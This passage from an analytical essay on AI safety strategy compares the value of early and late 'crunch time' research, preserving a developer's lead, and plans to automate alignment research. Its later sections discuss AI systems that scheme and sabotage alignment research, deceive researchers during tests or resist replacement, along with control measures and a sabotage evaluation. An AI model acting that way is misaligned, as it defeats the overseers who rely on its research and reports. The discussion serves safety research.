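The two calculations differ mainly in how much one person can delay AI. Someone who persuades a developer to adopt a test that later stops a dangerous deployment may offset months of work by thousands of people. Most people who try will achieve much less. Larsen and colleagues roughly estimated that an hour a researcher spent on delaying AI would yield the equivalent of 1.5 to 5 hours of research, and they were already revising that estimate when they published it. If the true figure were one-third below the low end, there would be no advantage over doing research.

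They nevertheless recommended a large shift. They thought about 80 per cent of alignment researchers were working directly on the problem, and wanted to reduce this to about 50 per cent. In a field of 1,000 people, this would remove 300 researcher-years of direct work each year. With a tenfold ratio, and with all 1,000 people back at alignment research in crunch time, the people who moved would have to gain 11 days of late time for each year they spent away, and the delay would have to come at the end.

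Habryka expected most attempts to buy time to do harm. He argued that telling people how powerful and dangerous AI will be often makes them want to help build it, so that they have a say in how people use it, and that efforts to influence AI companies from within had so far mainly helped them build AI faster. He counted buying time among the best things he himself could do, but worried about thousands of people trying it with little understanding of the field. If he is right, the average person who moves into this work gains no late time and may lose some, however much a late month is worth.

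### Spending and saving a lead

A delay today may also fail to lengthen crunch time. In November 2022 a commenter, Mau, suggested that Larsen and colleagues speak of buying "end time" rather than just time. If safety-conscious developers slow down now, they may even use up leads they will need at the end. Preparing standards, regulation and agreements between developers for the final period would add end time directly.

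Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of its nearest competitor, that the competitor never slows down, and that a late month is worth ten early ones. If the leader slows down by four months now, it has two months left for crunch time. The world gains four early months and two late ones, together worth 24 early months. If the leader saves its whole lead for crunch time, the world gains six late months, worth 60 early months. Powerful AI arrives on the same date in both cases.

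Larsen and colleagues estimated that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few other developers were, as a group, more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors. Members of such a group can use their shared lead only if they slow down at about the same time. Otherwise, another member may overtake the one that slows down.

Grace described a lead as part of a "slowing budget" that a developer might do better to use later. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a 2023 post in the series *Slowing AI*, agreed that a lead used now is not available later. But he thought that slowing AI early mostly does not make it harder to slow AI later, because a government that restricts dangerous AI today becomes more likely to have similar restrictions in the future. Early action can therefore help lengthen crunch time. Advocates still face the ordinary choice of how to divide their working hours between slowing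 AI now and preparing to slow it later.

The conflict arises when a measure slows the leaders more than everyone else. *Slowing AI* gives the example of a temporary ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP, a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Leading developers reach the limit first and have to wait, while their competitors can keep training larger models until they reach it too. When the ban ends, they all start again from roughly the same place, and the leaders have lost the head start they could have used to be cautious.

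Making computing power more expensive would slow all developers by roughly similar amounts, so it should leave the lead about as long as before. Slowing the spread of ideas would hold back the leader less than its competitors, who depend more on copying. A leader that publishes less can therefore both slow the field and lengthen its own lead. Stein-Perlman was less sure how much a mandatory pause on large training runs would delay dangerous AI, or how much of the leaders' advantage it would use up.

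A restriction can also cause a rebound when it ends. Stein-Perlman imagined a developer that would normally multiply its training computation by ten every year but is only allowed to double it. After two years it is using 4 times as much computation as at the start, instead of 100 times. If the government then lifts the limit, the developer can grow faster than tenfold a year until it has largely caught up. It would probably not catch up completely, because part of the tenfold growth depends on progress that the limit prevented.

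Christiano's calculation applies here in reverse. Suppose a restriction adds one early year, but the rebound afterwards shortens crunch time by a fraction f of a year. The restriction is then worthwhile only if late time is less than 1/f times as valuable as early time. If late time is ten times as valuable, the rebound must shorten crunch time by less than a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. Early restrictions can still be worthwhile, but this limit makes it important that they last into crunch time or that governments lift them gradually.

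The value of speeding up or slowing down AI in the early years therefore depends on f, which is uncertain. If f is close to zero, speeding up loses early time without adding any later, and slowing down gains early time without shortening the final period. If f is large, speeding up early may lengthen the final period enough to justify the lost time, while slowing down early may shorten it enough to do more harm than good. Stein-Perlman leaned towards the first possibility, thinking that speeding AI up generally loses time without lengthening the final period, though he would have welcomed an exception.

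Waiting has its own risks. Stein-Perlman expected more people to recognise the danger near the end, which would make slowing down easier. But slowing down could also become harder, because companies would have more money at stake and more of them might be close to the frontier. A leader may also lose its lead before using it, since competitors can hire its staff, copy its methods or outspend it. One participant in these discussions asked why anyone should expect the leaders of 2022 to stay ahead.

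The leader therefore has to estimate the chance that a month of lead will still exist in crunch time and that the leader will be willing to spend it. If a late month is worth ten early ones, saving the month is better when that chance is above 10 per cent, but if a late month is worth only two, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. Saving a lead can also help even if the leader doesn't stop alone because, as Stein-Perlman pointed out, larger leads mean fewer developers at the frontier, and a few developers can more easily agree to slow down together.

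## 2023: Why work in the last years may go badly

The trades described so far assume that people can do good work in late time. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes listed reasons to doubt this in *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023). AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Byrnes used "endgame safety" for the work that people did not or could not do in advance, and so have to do in the last moments before somebody runs a system that could get irreversibly out of control, or even afterwards.

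He accepted that some of this work is unavoidable, since nobody can check a line of code for bugs before someone has written it. But he disagreed with people who conclude from its importance that the endgame should come soon, or that resources should move from present research to endgame research.

Byrnes's endgame differs slightly from crunch time because he was mainly thinking of people who know more about AGI and have early versions of it to test, and hardly at all of AI systems doing the research. His objections therefore apply most directly to the nearsightedness argument, and some may not hold once AI systems do much of the research.

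### Bringing the endgame forward

Byrnes saw no reason to hurry toward the endgame, since it will come sooner or later. He compared hurrying to having all alignment researchers hibernate for some years and then go back to work. If AGI is fifteen years away and somebody brings it forward to ten, researchers lose five years and then face the same endgame. In Christiano's calculation, this is the case where f is zero.

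Byrnes applied this to his own conversations with other alignment researchers, who sometimes asked how he thought people would build AGI because the answer would help their safety work. He preferred not to say, since a correct answer might help someone build AGI sooner. He reasoned that if the idea was right, somebody would eventually publish it, and the researchers could start the work that depended on it then. Meanwhile they could do other useful work, or plan for each possible answer. If a company discovered the idea and kept it secret, its safety team could use it, and keeping it secret would give the company more time for endgame safety.

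A commenter objected that hardly anyone believes in hurrying for its own sake. Kaj Sotala, one of the people Byrnes had cited, had argued that capabilities research now would buy a *longer* period in which more effective alignment research is possible, which is quite different from hibernating. Byrnes revised the post, moved his discussion of Sotala's argument from a footnote into the main text, and regretted his snarky tone. He still thought that some people held the cruder view, and pointed to another comment under his post, which suggested that researchers would make more progress if they worked as though the endgame had already come, because by then nobody would have secrets to protect.

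The better version usually depends on computing overhang. If chips keep improving while nobody knows how to build AGI, the first developer to work it out can immediately run AGI on an enormous scale. An earlier AGI would have fewer chips available, so it might improve more slowly and leave a longer endgame. Byrnes thought applying this argument required guessing which obstacles would be overcome first. Sotala had counted a better understanding of neuroscience as harmful because it would shorten the endgame, but someone could equally argue that it was what was needed because it would start the endgame sooner. Byrnes also suspected that the chips of 2023 were more than sufficient for AGI, in which case hurrying could not prevent an overhang.

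So the hibernation comparison works as an argument against people who simply want to get to the endgame, but it assumes the point in dispute with Sotala. There is also a limit to how long researchers can work usefully without better AI. One commenter who agreed with Byrnes thought that alignment research would eventually have stalled if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for fifty years, though the field was nowhere near that limit.

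Another commenter's reason for an early endgame does involve AI labour. In the commenter's example, three developers have the most powerful models, and one of them, Anthropic, focuses largely on safety. If AI systems started doing much of the world's research immediately, about one-third of that automated research might go to safety. After two more years, two other big technology companies and three startups might have similar models, and the safety share would fall to one-eighth.

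If the total amount of automated research, R, is the same in both cases, starting earlier adds R/3 − R/8, or about 0.21R, to safety research but loses two years of work by human researchers. The gain equals the loss when R is 9.6 times what the alignment field produces in a year, which is fairly easy to reach if AI systems are doing research for the whole industry.

However, the total would probably not stay the same. If each of the five newcomers brings as many AI systems as each of the original three had, Anthropic does as much safety research as before, and only its share falls. The newcomers would still do harm if their capabilities research shortened crunch time, but the gain of 0.21R would disappear. The one-third figure also depends on Anthropic devoting nearly all its automated research to safety, far more than Cotra's suggestion of 100 workers in 100,000.

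The commenter listed some of the other assumptions. The AI systems would have to be safe enough to use and able to do alignment research that matters, and safety-minded people would need a way to bring the endgame forward. The commenter worried that developers would automate whatever was easy to automate and neglect the central problems.

### Moving research to the end

Byrnes also rejected the conclusion that money and people should move from present research to endgame research, which is closer to the comparison claim than the other conclusion he rejected. He agreed that endgame researchers would be better informed but thought they would also face serious disadvantages.

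The main obstacle to delay is competition. If careful researchers do not deploy AGI soon, somebody less careful probably will. Byrnes expected delays to be even harder to arrange in the last years before AGI than in 2023, because many powerful actors would then think they could reach AGI with a final sprint.

More workers cannot fully make up for the shortage of time. Conceptual research, which tries to find the right way to think about a problem, may take years, and other people may need years more to understand and accept the result. Byrnes gave the examples of evolution and plate tectonics, which gained acceptance gradually, partly because a new generation replaced the doubters. He also named the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Jeff Hawkins, who had rejected basic safety arguments for years. This example is less convincing because Hawkins had written at length about his reasons. Only someone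 who already thinks he is wrong will see this as slow persuasion rather than ordinary disagreement.

If safety needs complicated tools and infrastructure, people have to design, build, test and repair them. A rapidly growing field also has to hire people who know less or need training. If new researchers need a year to become useful and the endgame lasts a year, hiring them when it starts achieves almost nothing. Research done now therefore helps the later effort by producing people who already know the subject.

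Timing also affects which kind of AI people build. While several approaches are still possible, a safety finding may persuade developers to choose one over another. Once a route to AGI is widely known and nearly complete, a safer alternative would have great difficulty catching up. A correct finding, well supported by experiments on real systems, could therefore come too late to influence the choice.

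Byrnes also questioned how much those experiments would help. Suppose an early AGI deceives researchers every time they run a certain test. They can reproduce the failure, but they may not know how to fix it. They might train the system until it passes the test, and so make it better at hiding its deception. Or they might find that the whole approach is wrong and have no time to start again.

Finally, the endgame might already have begun. Byrnes doubted this, but thought some people should plan for it because nobody could be very confident about how many new ideas AGI still required.

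Several of these objections are that late time will be short, but that does not make an extra month of it less valuable. If researchers have to rebuild a system and need twelve months, a six-month endgame is too short and a seventh month would not help, but six extra months would let them finish. Byrnes's argument is therefore a good reason not to postpone research, but it may also be a reason to extend late time, if someone can extend it enough.

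### Serial and parallel research

Byrnes cited *A note about differential technological development*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, for the claim that conceptual research takes years. Soares was answering researchers who defend their work by saying that it advances alignment more than it advances capabilities. He thought most such work did more harm than good, because it used up time needed for research that has to be done in sequence, in exchange for research that people could do in parallel.

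His example assumes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. He suggested that it would more realistically take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The remaining 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish.

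If n people work on the parallel part, and four others start the serial pieces immediately, the shortest possible time in years is

T = max(25, 900/n)

With at least 36 people on the parallel part, the research takes 25 years. Forty researchers can therefore finish as quickly as 4,000. If AGI is 26 years away, they have one year to spare. If an advance brings AGI forward by two years, they have only 24 years and cannot finish, even if the same advance completes all 900 years of parallel research.

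Soares thought that most work that consists of observing AI systems can be done in parallel. With good enough tools for seeing what happens inside a system, many researchers could study how it thinks at the same time. He thought theoretical work is more serial, because it is hard to produce something like Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, unless somebody withdraws for a few years to rethink the basic concepts. Some fields have also needed a new generation that learned the flawed concepts well enough to replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of such rethinking, five years of intense work at the end will not be enough.

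He did not expect the final period to last much more than a handful of years. Several groups may discover the same thing at about the same time, researchers tend to publish important ideas before they see the danger, and computer security is generally poor. He also expected excited developers to convince themselves that it was fine to continue.

The 25 years and the proportions of serial and parallel work are assumptions. Soares called the model a toy, and his historical examples don't show that alignment resembles general relativity more than engineering. One commenter pointed out that engineering is much easier to divide, as the rapid technological progress during wars suggests. Another replied that alignment was not yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that a large workforce could help only after someone had worked out how to align AI even in principle.

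Another objection was that people may not need a complete theory. They might develop practical methods for aligning systems of about human ability, then use those systems to develop methods for the next ones. The commenter called this "alignment escape velocity". It works only if the methods stay ahead of capabilities, which probably requires either slow progress in capabilities or an agreement not to build systems that people don't yet know how to align.

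It also matters how serial capabilities research is. If building AGI requires its own long chain of ideas, a project that advances only the capabilities work that can be done in parallel may hardly bring AGI closer. The commenter who raised this suspected that Soares expected few serial steps to remain. In that case, more workers can speed up capabilities research but not alignment research, which is the worst combination for a plan that relies on crunch time.

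One commenter thought the important quantity was the time between people understanding the basic shape of AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence. Each doubling of that time seemed to them worth perhaps 0.5 to 1 per cent of the future's value. Another expected the time to be negative, because people would build superintelligence before understanding what was in it. For example, they might use a genetic algorithm, which generates many designs and keeps the ones that work best.

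In Soares's model, late time has no special value. A two-year delay adds two years of serial work whether it comes now or at the end, as long as somebody is working throughout. But adding researchers also helps little in the model, because only four people have to start early and any beyond the first forty achieve nothing. Someone who accepts the model should want the right people to begin soon and then as much calendar time as possible, whenever it comes.

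### Planning for a midgame and an endgame

Buck Shlegeris (2023), who worked at the independent alignment organisation Redwood Research, turned similar concerns into a personal plan in *A freshman year during the AI midgame*. In April 2023 he thought the "early game", before AI became a mainstream interest, had ended within the previous year. The midgame would last until AGI was imminent. In the endgame, companies would see themselves as building models that would soon transform the world and might take control of it.

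For planning purposes, he allowed four years for the midgame, deliberately fewer than his median estimate, and three for the endgame, about what he expected. He thought people should not count on having time in the endgame to develop fundamentally new alignment techniques, and should plan mostly to carry out techniques whose ingredients already seemed applicable. He acknowledged that this might change if AI systems did most of the work, but did not think anyone should rely on that.

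This is a less gloomy view of late work than Byrnes's, because preparation can make that work much more productive. Shlegeris gave an example in which AI systems make so many decisions on their own that people can review only about 0.1 per cent of them. To choose which ones to review, the team could look for unusual behaviour, concentrate on high-stakes decisions, or do both. A person who had spent four years on this problem would be extremely useful to a developer that suddenly faced it. Researchers could also prepare by learning a subject well enough to direct a group of AI systems working on it.

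He had assumed that most of his impact would come in the midgame, but after a few weeks' thought he was less sure. He planned to put about 70 per cent of his effort into midgame research, 20 per cent into learning things without immediate benefits, and a little into endgame plans. He also expected to change how he worked. In the midgame he constructed artificial examples of dangerous behaviour, but in the endgame researchers might find such behaviour in the models they already had. He would then probably need to work at a large developer or closely with one.

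### If AI systems do the research

AI workers largely remove the hiring problem. Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that new copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experimental records immediately. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together.

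But the increase is limited, because research in his model progresses according to whichever is scarcer, the supply of workers and equipment or the ability to divide and coordinate their work. If a developer can run 100,000 AI researchers but can coordinate only 5,000, adding another 100,000 does not help. Copies of one system may also share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Shared biases are a particular problem for conceptual research, where somebody has to notice that everyone else has the wrong idea. Developers may eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, but nobody has properly measured how many AI researchers can work together before most of them duplicate each other's work.

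AI systems can also think faster, which helps with serial work in a way that additional copies do not. Suppose a chain of research takes people T years, that thinking takes up a fraction h of this time, and that AI systems think s times as fast. If nothing else changes, the chain now takes

T × (h/s + 1 − h)

For one of Soares's 25-year pieces, the results are:

| Share of the time spent thinking | With thinking 10 times faster | With thinking 100 times faster |
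|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 years | 3 months |
| 80% | 7 years | 5.2 years |
| 50% | 13.8 years | 12.6 years |

Faster thinking could therefore save the most time on pure theory, which Soares thought was the hardest work to hurry, provided that AI systems can do it. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* accepts that conceptual breakthroughs may be harder to automate than routine research, but argues that AI companies have good reasons to try because many other fields need such breakthroughs too. If the companies fail, s will not apply to the most important part of alignment research.

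Experiments are harder to shorten. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but each run gets shorter only with technical advances such as faster chips. Learning how a system behaves over a year of real use takes a year, unless researchers find a convincing substitute. The same limits apply to capabilities research, so they may also make crunch time longer. Whether this helps depends on whether they slow alignment research or capabilities research more.

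Faster research does not remove competition either, since competitors will also have AI systems. AI workers could develop a safer alternative to the leading approach, but others would be improving the leading approach at the same time. AI workers could also test thousands of fixes for a reproducible failure, but people would still have to tell a real fix from one that hides the problem, which is harder if they cannot trust the systems running the tests. If the solution is to start again with a four-month training run, a developer with a three-month lead cannot finish before competitors catch up.

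AI systems can draft a treaty in minutes, but governments still have to negotiate it, persuade their legislatures and set up inspections. Although Carlsmith expects a great deal from automated alignment research, he argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* for holding back capabilities, because people need enough time at each stage to make the next one safe.

The research multiplier therefore does not apply to everything that has to happen in crunch time. A month of crunch time may be worth twenty earlier months for writing and testing code, but only one for negotiating an agreement. If an agreement takes two years to negotiate and crunch time lasts one, starting negotiations a year before crunch time helps as much as making crunch time a year longer, and is probably much easier to arrange.

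## 2023 to 2025: Plans to have AI systems do alignment research

Byrnes and Soares were mostly objecting to plans in which people do the late work. From 2023 onward, writers who valued late work usually expected AI systems to do most of it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra said that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all relied on AI systems to help make later systems safe, though some were vaguer than others about a distinct crunch time. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* calls this plan "alignment bootstrapping". A developer builds AI that can do AI research but cannot yet threaten humanity's survival, then uses it to speed up alignment research, hopefully enough to solve the remaining problems.

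### How much work fits into a lead

Lukas Finnveden, who worked at Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2023 how much alignment research an AI developer could do with a lead over its competitors. He expected AI systems to become useful for alignment and for capabilities research at about the same time. He thought that once they could speed up alignment research more than threefold, superintelligence would be months or years away, unless people deliberately slowed AI development.

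Finnveden then argued that a cautious coalition of developers in a race should keep advancing as fast as its competitors, which preserves its lead as long as none of its technology leaks. It should stop when further progress would create a significant risk of AI taking over, and put all its effort into alignment until the others catch up. Stopping earlier would use up its lead while its AI systems are less productive, but if it stops later, it may already have lost control. He accepted that a real coalition would slow down gradually.

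He supposed that 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), produced by a model in ten parallel streams of ten, advance alignment as much as one second of a human researcher's work. He assumed a model trained for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023. The same chips could then run enough copies to produce about 20 million tokens per second, at about 50 per second in each stream.

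One simulated researcher uses ten streams, or 500 tokens per second, so the chips can run 40,000 of them. Each does five seconds of human work per second and works 24 hours a day instead of eight, which makes it 15 times as fast as a person. A month of lead therefore gives as much work as 40,000 people would do in 15 months. Finnveden's figure was 15,000 people, apparently because he counted the longer working day in the speed but left it out of the total. The difference hardly matters, because he had more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens per second of human work.

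Forty thousand people working for 15 months is 50,000 researcher-years. The 300 alignment researchers in the forum user's estimate would need 167 years to do that much work. If output grows only with the square root of headcount, one month would still produce as much as about 14 years of their work.

Finnveden listed several ways the plan could yield much less. If the work needs human supervision, people may be too few or too slow to provide it. He imagined AI systems writing huge programs in programming languages they had invented, and a person trying to decide whether one line creates a security hole. If thieves copied the coalition's model, the coalition would lose its lead at once and would mainly have helped incautious developers build superintelligence sooner. The coalition might also have to sell its systems to pay for training them, which would probably reveal something about how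 they work.

He nevertheless thought people's eventual understanding of alignment might depend less on earlier work than on whether the key developers could slow down near the end. This supports the marginal-value claim and, to some extent, the comparison claim. But he did not want anyone to count on it. He found the prospect of automating alignment research on a short deadline very scary and thought a collective slowdown would be much safer.

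### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith took up the same plan in two essays in 2025. The first, *AI for AI safety*, covered using AI labour for safety in general, and the second covered automating alignment research. He summarised both in a talk at Anthropic that April, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. He used a simple model that compares the capability frontier, which is the most powerful system a developer has built, with the safety range, which is the level of capability it knows how to make safe. The developer has to keep the frontier within the safety range all the way to superintelligence.

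AI systems can move both the safety range and the capability frontier. In the capability feedback loop, they help build more capable systems, which then help build still more capable ones. In the safety feedback loop, they help with alignment research, risk assessment, coordination and governance. Some of this work extends the safety range and some of it holds back the frontier. At every stage, the safety loop has to either outpace the capability loop or restrain it. Carlsmith was most worried about AI systems doing the capabilities research while alignment still depends on a few slow humans.

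Carlsmith's intermediate goal was an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He took the idea from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. In his second essay, Carlsmith argued that building an alignment MVP is no harder than aligning a superintelligence directly, because an aligned superintelligence would qualify as one. So if humans could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP and finish sooner with its help. If they couldn't, they might still be able to build the MVP. He acknowledged that research at this level might not be enough, however much of it was done, in which case people would have to avoid building superintelligence or find another source of better researchers.

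### When everything speeds up

AI systems that speed up alignment research may also shorten the time left for it. Suppose, for illustration, that the last stretch before AI becomes uncontrollable would take 24 months if people did all the research. If AI systems make all research eight times faster, the stretch takes 3 months. Alignment researchers and their AI systems still get 24 months of work done at human speed, but each additional month would now add 8 months of such work.

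More generally, let M be the length of the stretch at human speed, c the speed-up in capabilities research and a the speed-up in alignment research. Then:

length of the stretch = M / c

alignment work done in it = M × a / c

work added by one preserved month = a

A preserved month here is a month when capabilities research pauses at a level people can still control while alignment research continues at the same speed.

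| Capabilities speed-up | Alignment speed-up | Length of the stretch | Alignment work done, in months at human speed | Added by one preserved month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24 months | 24 | 1 |
| 8 times | 8 times | 3 months | 24 | 8 |
| 8 times | 4 times | 3 months | 12 | 4 |
| 8 times | None | 3 months | 3 | 1 |
| 8 times | 16 times | 3 months | 48 | 16 |

If alignment research speeds up only fourfold, the total halves to 12 months of work. In that case, AI has made the overall position worse, but a preserved month still adds four times as much work as it would have without AI. This is because the total depends on the ratio of the two speed-ups, while the value of a preserved month depends only on the speed-up in alignment research.

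If nine years (108 months) of work come first, the last stretch accounts for 18 per cent of all alignment work when both kinds of research run eight times faster, the same share as with no AI help. If alignment research runs only four times faster, the share falls to 10 per cent. The earlier example with a multiplier of 20 gave a much larger share because it fixed the last stretch at a full year, however fast the AI systems worked. At a speed-up of eight, the last stretch would need to be 13.5 months long to match the nine early years, which means extending the original three months by 10.5.

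A short window therefore weakens the share claim but not the marginal-value claim. The comparison claim is less secure, because acceleration can also make a month harder to preserve. Suppose the leader is six months ahead at human research speed. If AI makes both the leader and its competitors eight times faster, the competitors catch up in about three weeks. In that time the leader can do six months' worth of alignment work, the same amount it could have done with a six-month lead and no AI.

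In Finnveden's model, the lead does not shrink in this way, because a competitor gets the faster research only when it reaches the leader's level. The lead does shrink if competitors can buy or steal the systems that speed up research. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra guessed that the leading companies would be within about a month of each other at the start of crunch time, and would still be selling access to their systems. The leader might then have only about a month before others reached the same level, though gaps could widen later, since in a self-reinforcing process the developer that reaches each stage first pulls further ahead.

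### Research that people cannot evaluate

People need to be able to evaluate the results of alignment research to train AI systems to do it and to notice when the systems do it badly. Carlsmith thought some kinds of alignment research were much harder to evaluate than others.

The easiest research to evaluate aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on programming tasks. A larger part of alignment research is like ordinary experimental science, in which researchers also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. He was fairly optimistic about automating this work, because scientists have a good record of evaluating such research and companies will want to solve the same difficulties in biology and physics. Alignment researchers can also repeat experiments quickly and read or change anything inside a model, which neuroscientists cannot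 do with a brain.

He was more worried about conceptual research, by which he meant work that people cannot yet check with experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. Examples are a new account of how AI could become dangerous, or an overall argument that a system is safe. People have to judge such work by thinking and arguing about it, as philosophers and political thinkers have long done without settling many of their disagreements.

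AI systems can help people evaluate research, for instance by splitting a large judgement into smaller ones or by debating the answer in front of a human judge. But this may work only up to a point. Carlsmith's talk gave the example of online workers with no physics training assessing a new result in string theory. They might fail even if they could divide up the task and listen to AI systems debate it. Research at the level of a top expert should be easier for humans to evaluate, because the task is closer to judging a colleague's work.

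People also consider where a result came from. A detective believes a detailed alibi partly because it came from an ordinary person rather than a superintelligence. To judge AI research this way, people would learn how a system behaves on tasks they can check and use that to predict how it will behave on tasks they cannot. Researchers could train a system on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones whose answers they know, and use the results to estimate how far to trust it on problems they can't check. They could also look for signs of its motives in its internal workings.

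Carlsmith's plan was to automate experimental alignment research first and use it to improve methods of evaluation. AI systems could insert errors into philosophical arguments and measure how often AI-assisted reviewers catch them. They could also forecast what would happen in simulated civilisations, then run the simulations to check the forecasts. With better methods, people could then use AI for conceptual research. He was cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP would not require major conceptual advances that people cannot test. The early results fit the order he proposed but do not test its later steps. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers only measurable tasks and warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research.

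*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a reason to expect alignment to lag behind capabilities. A developer can train an AI system to make money with a pretend trading account, then a real one, and eventually a whole company. Each test is more informative and riskier than the last, but the developer learns from it and can usually recover from a failure. Nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and correct the training. Safer substitutes include asking human judges whether research looks good, which may reward convincing but flawed work.

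A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that capabilities research can ultimately be judged by revenue or by chip and electricity production, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty. Capabilities research might therefore simply be easier to automate, the commenter suggested, however hard people try. In the 2026 talk *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen also expected automation to speed up capabilities much more than alignment.

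These arguments make the fourfold row of the table more plausible than the eightfold one, but they are strongest for systems that people cannot safely test at all. Carlsmith's alignment MVP is much weaker than those systems, and he pointed out that rocket and nuclear engineers learn enough from experiments to judge the safety of designs they have not yet tried. A commenter on *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* suggested instead that alignment may gain more than capabilities from additional labour, because a shortage of researchers holds it back more and because people can do some of the theory with hardly any computing power.

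Bad evaluation can be dangerous as well as wasteful. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI research agents could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) without intending to deceive. Human researchers make undetected errors too, but errors in automated research may be harder to find. Agents that share the same weights and training data are also more likely to make the same mistakes, so a second agent's agreement is less reassuring than a second person's would be. A developer that trusted a misleading safety case could end a pause too early.

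### Deliberate sabotage

An AI system that seeks power for itself may do bad alignment research on purpose, by hiding mistakes in its results or withholding ideas that people would have recognised as good. Carlsmith calls such systems schemers and treats them separately because they change the problem in several ways. An employer who suspects a saboteur needs many more checks than one who suspects that someone is only chasing good performance reviews.

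Success in other fields is also much less comforting, because a schemer can do honest capabilities research and sabotage only alignment. Ordinary difficulties of evaluation, if they hold back AI research in general, slow down capabilities too. In the table, such sabotage would lower the alignment speed-up while leaving the capabilities speed-up at eight. If alignment gets no speed-up, only 3 months of alignment work are done in the stretch instead of 24.

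Carlsmith saw three ways around the problem of scheming. The AI systems might not scheme in the first place, which he found plausible if the first systems good at research closely resemble the models of early 2025, which he thought were quite unlikely to be scheming. Developers might instead detect and prevent scheming, perhaps with help from automated experiments, or use systems that have only short, limited tasks and no long-term goals. As a last resort, they might get useful work from systems that do scheme, by checking the output closely and blocking other dangerous actions. He thought this option should scare people, and that developers in that position should first look for a different plan. If they did try it, they would have to concentrate on experimental research, where people can check results directly, and use the results to get rid of the schemers as soon as possible.

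Some people think that any AI capable of serious science would scheme by default. Carlsmith thought that even then, developers might detect and prevent the scheming. If they failed, they would have to rely on the last resort, and how much of the research they could use would depend on how much of it people could check. He didn't analyse the view in depth but noted that it makes strong predictions about which kinds of science non-scheming systems will be able to do.

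The same difficulty arises when AI systems are assigned to other protective work. In the 80,000 Hours conversation, Cotra's interviewer suggested that alignment might be the worst use for an AI nobody trusts. Cotra replied that a misaligned system would have similar reasons to do a bad job on defences against biological weapons, if it wanted to threaten people with such weapons later. It would also have reasons to undermine tools that help people think clearly, because people using them might realise it was misaligned. She was fairly confident, though, that control techniques could get useful work from early systems that were not yet vastly more intelligent than people.

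The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested directly for sabotage. AISI had models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and gave them safety research tasks, in some cases combined with a threat to replace the model. It compared these with ordinary research tasks to see whether the purpose of the work changed the models' behaviour. It found no confirmed sabotage, which is good news about the models tested. But with no real cases to learn from, AISI found it hard to tune the automated grader used to detect sabotage, and people had to review the transcripts. More capable models could also be better at hiding what they do.

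### Cotra's twelve months

When Cotra recorded her interview on 20 October 2025, she expected AI systems to surpass the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s. She was mainly concerned with the point when AI fully or almost fully automates AI research. She thought progress that people had expected to take ten, twenty or thirty years might then take a year or two, or even six months. Her default assumption was that a superintelligence that could easily take over the world would arrive about twelve months after that point.

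If ten years of capabilities progress happens in those twelve months, capabilities research has sped up tenfold. The same speed-up in alignment research would allow ten years of alignment work in that time, and a fourfold speed-up would allow four years. Cotra thought twelve months was not enough to get everything in order. Twelve months meets her condition that the window last at least six months to a year without a drastic slowdown, but only if developers notice that the window has opened and use most of it.

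They may not notice quickly. Cotra did not expect benchmark scores to alert people, because AI systems keep reaching the top of each benchmark and researchers then replace it with a harder one. She still wanted companies to publish their best internal scores at fixed intervals, such as every three months, even when they had no product to release. She was more interested in how many of a company's code changes were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI systems, since having people approve everything limits the speed of research. The clearest sign would be a company making discoveries faster, but this would come very late.

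She also thought the public should see this information. Government agencies with few technical staff might be too slow to interpret it, and a warning from a small group of officials might not persuade anyone to act. If people take three months to agree that crunch time has begun, they lose a quarter of the twelve-month window. In the three-month example above, the same delay would use up the whole window, and preserving a fourth month would help only if people were ready to use it.

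The AI systems also have to be good at more than AI research, as Cotra had warned. She expected them to perform worse on tasks further from machine learning and software engineering. AI systems learn most easily when they get quick feedback on whether they succeeded, so training one to write a persuasive plan is easier than training one to manage the thousands of people and robots who would spend a year carrying it out. Some protective measures, such as stockpiling equipment, may take too long to leave until crunch time.

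But crunch time may also help fill these skill gaps, because a developer could direct systems that are good at AI research to build an AI that is better at moral philosophy or biodefence. This would take up some of the available time and require the developer to divert its best researchers from the race.

### The share of AI labour that goes to safety

Cotra had reason to doubt that companies would redirect enough AI labour to safety. Wiblin, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, noted in his summary that none had committed to redirecting a specific share of it during crunch time.

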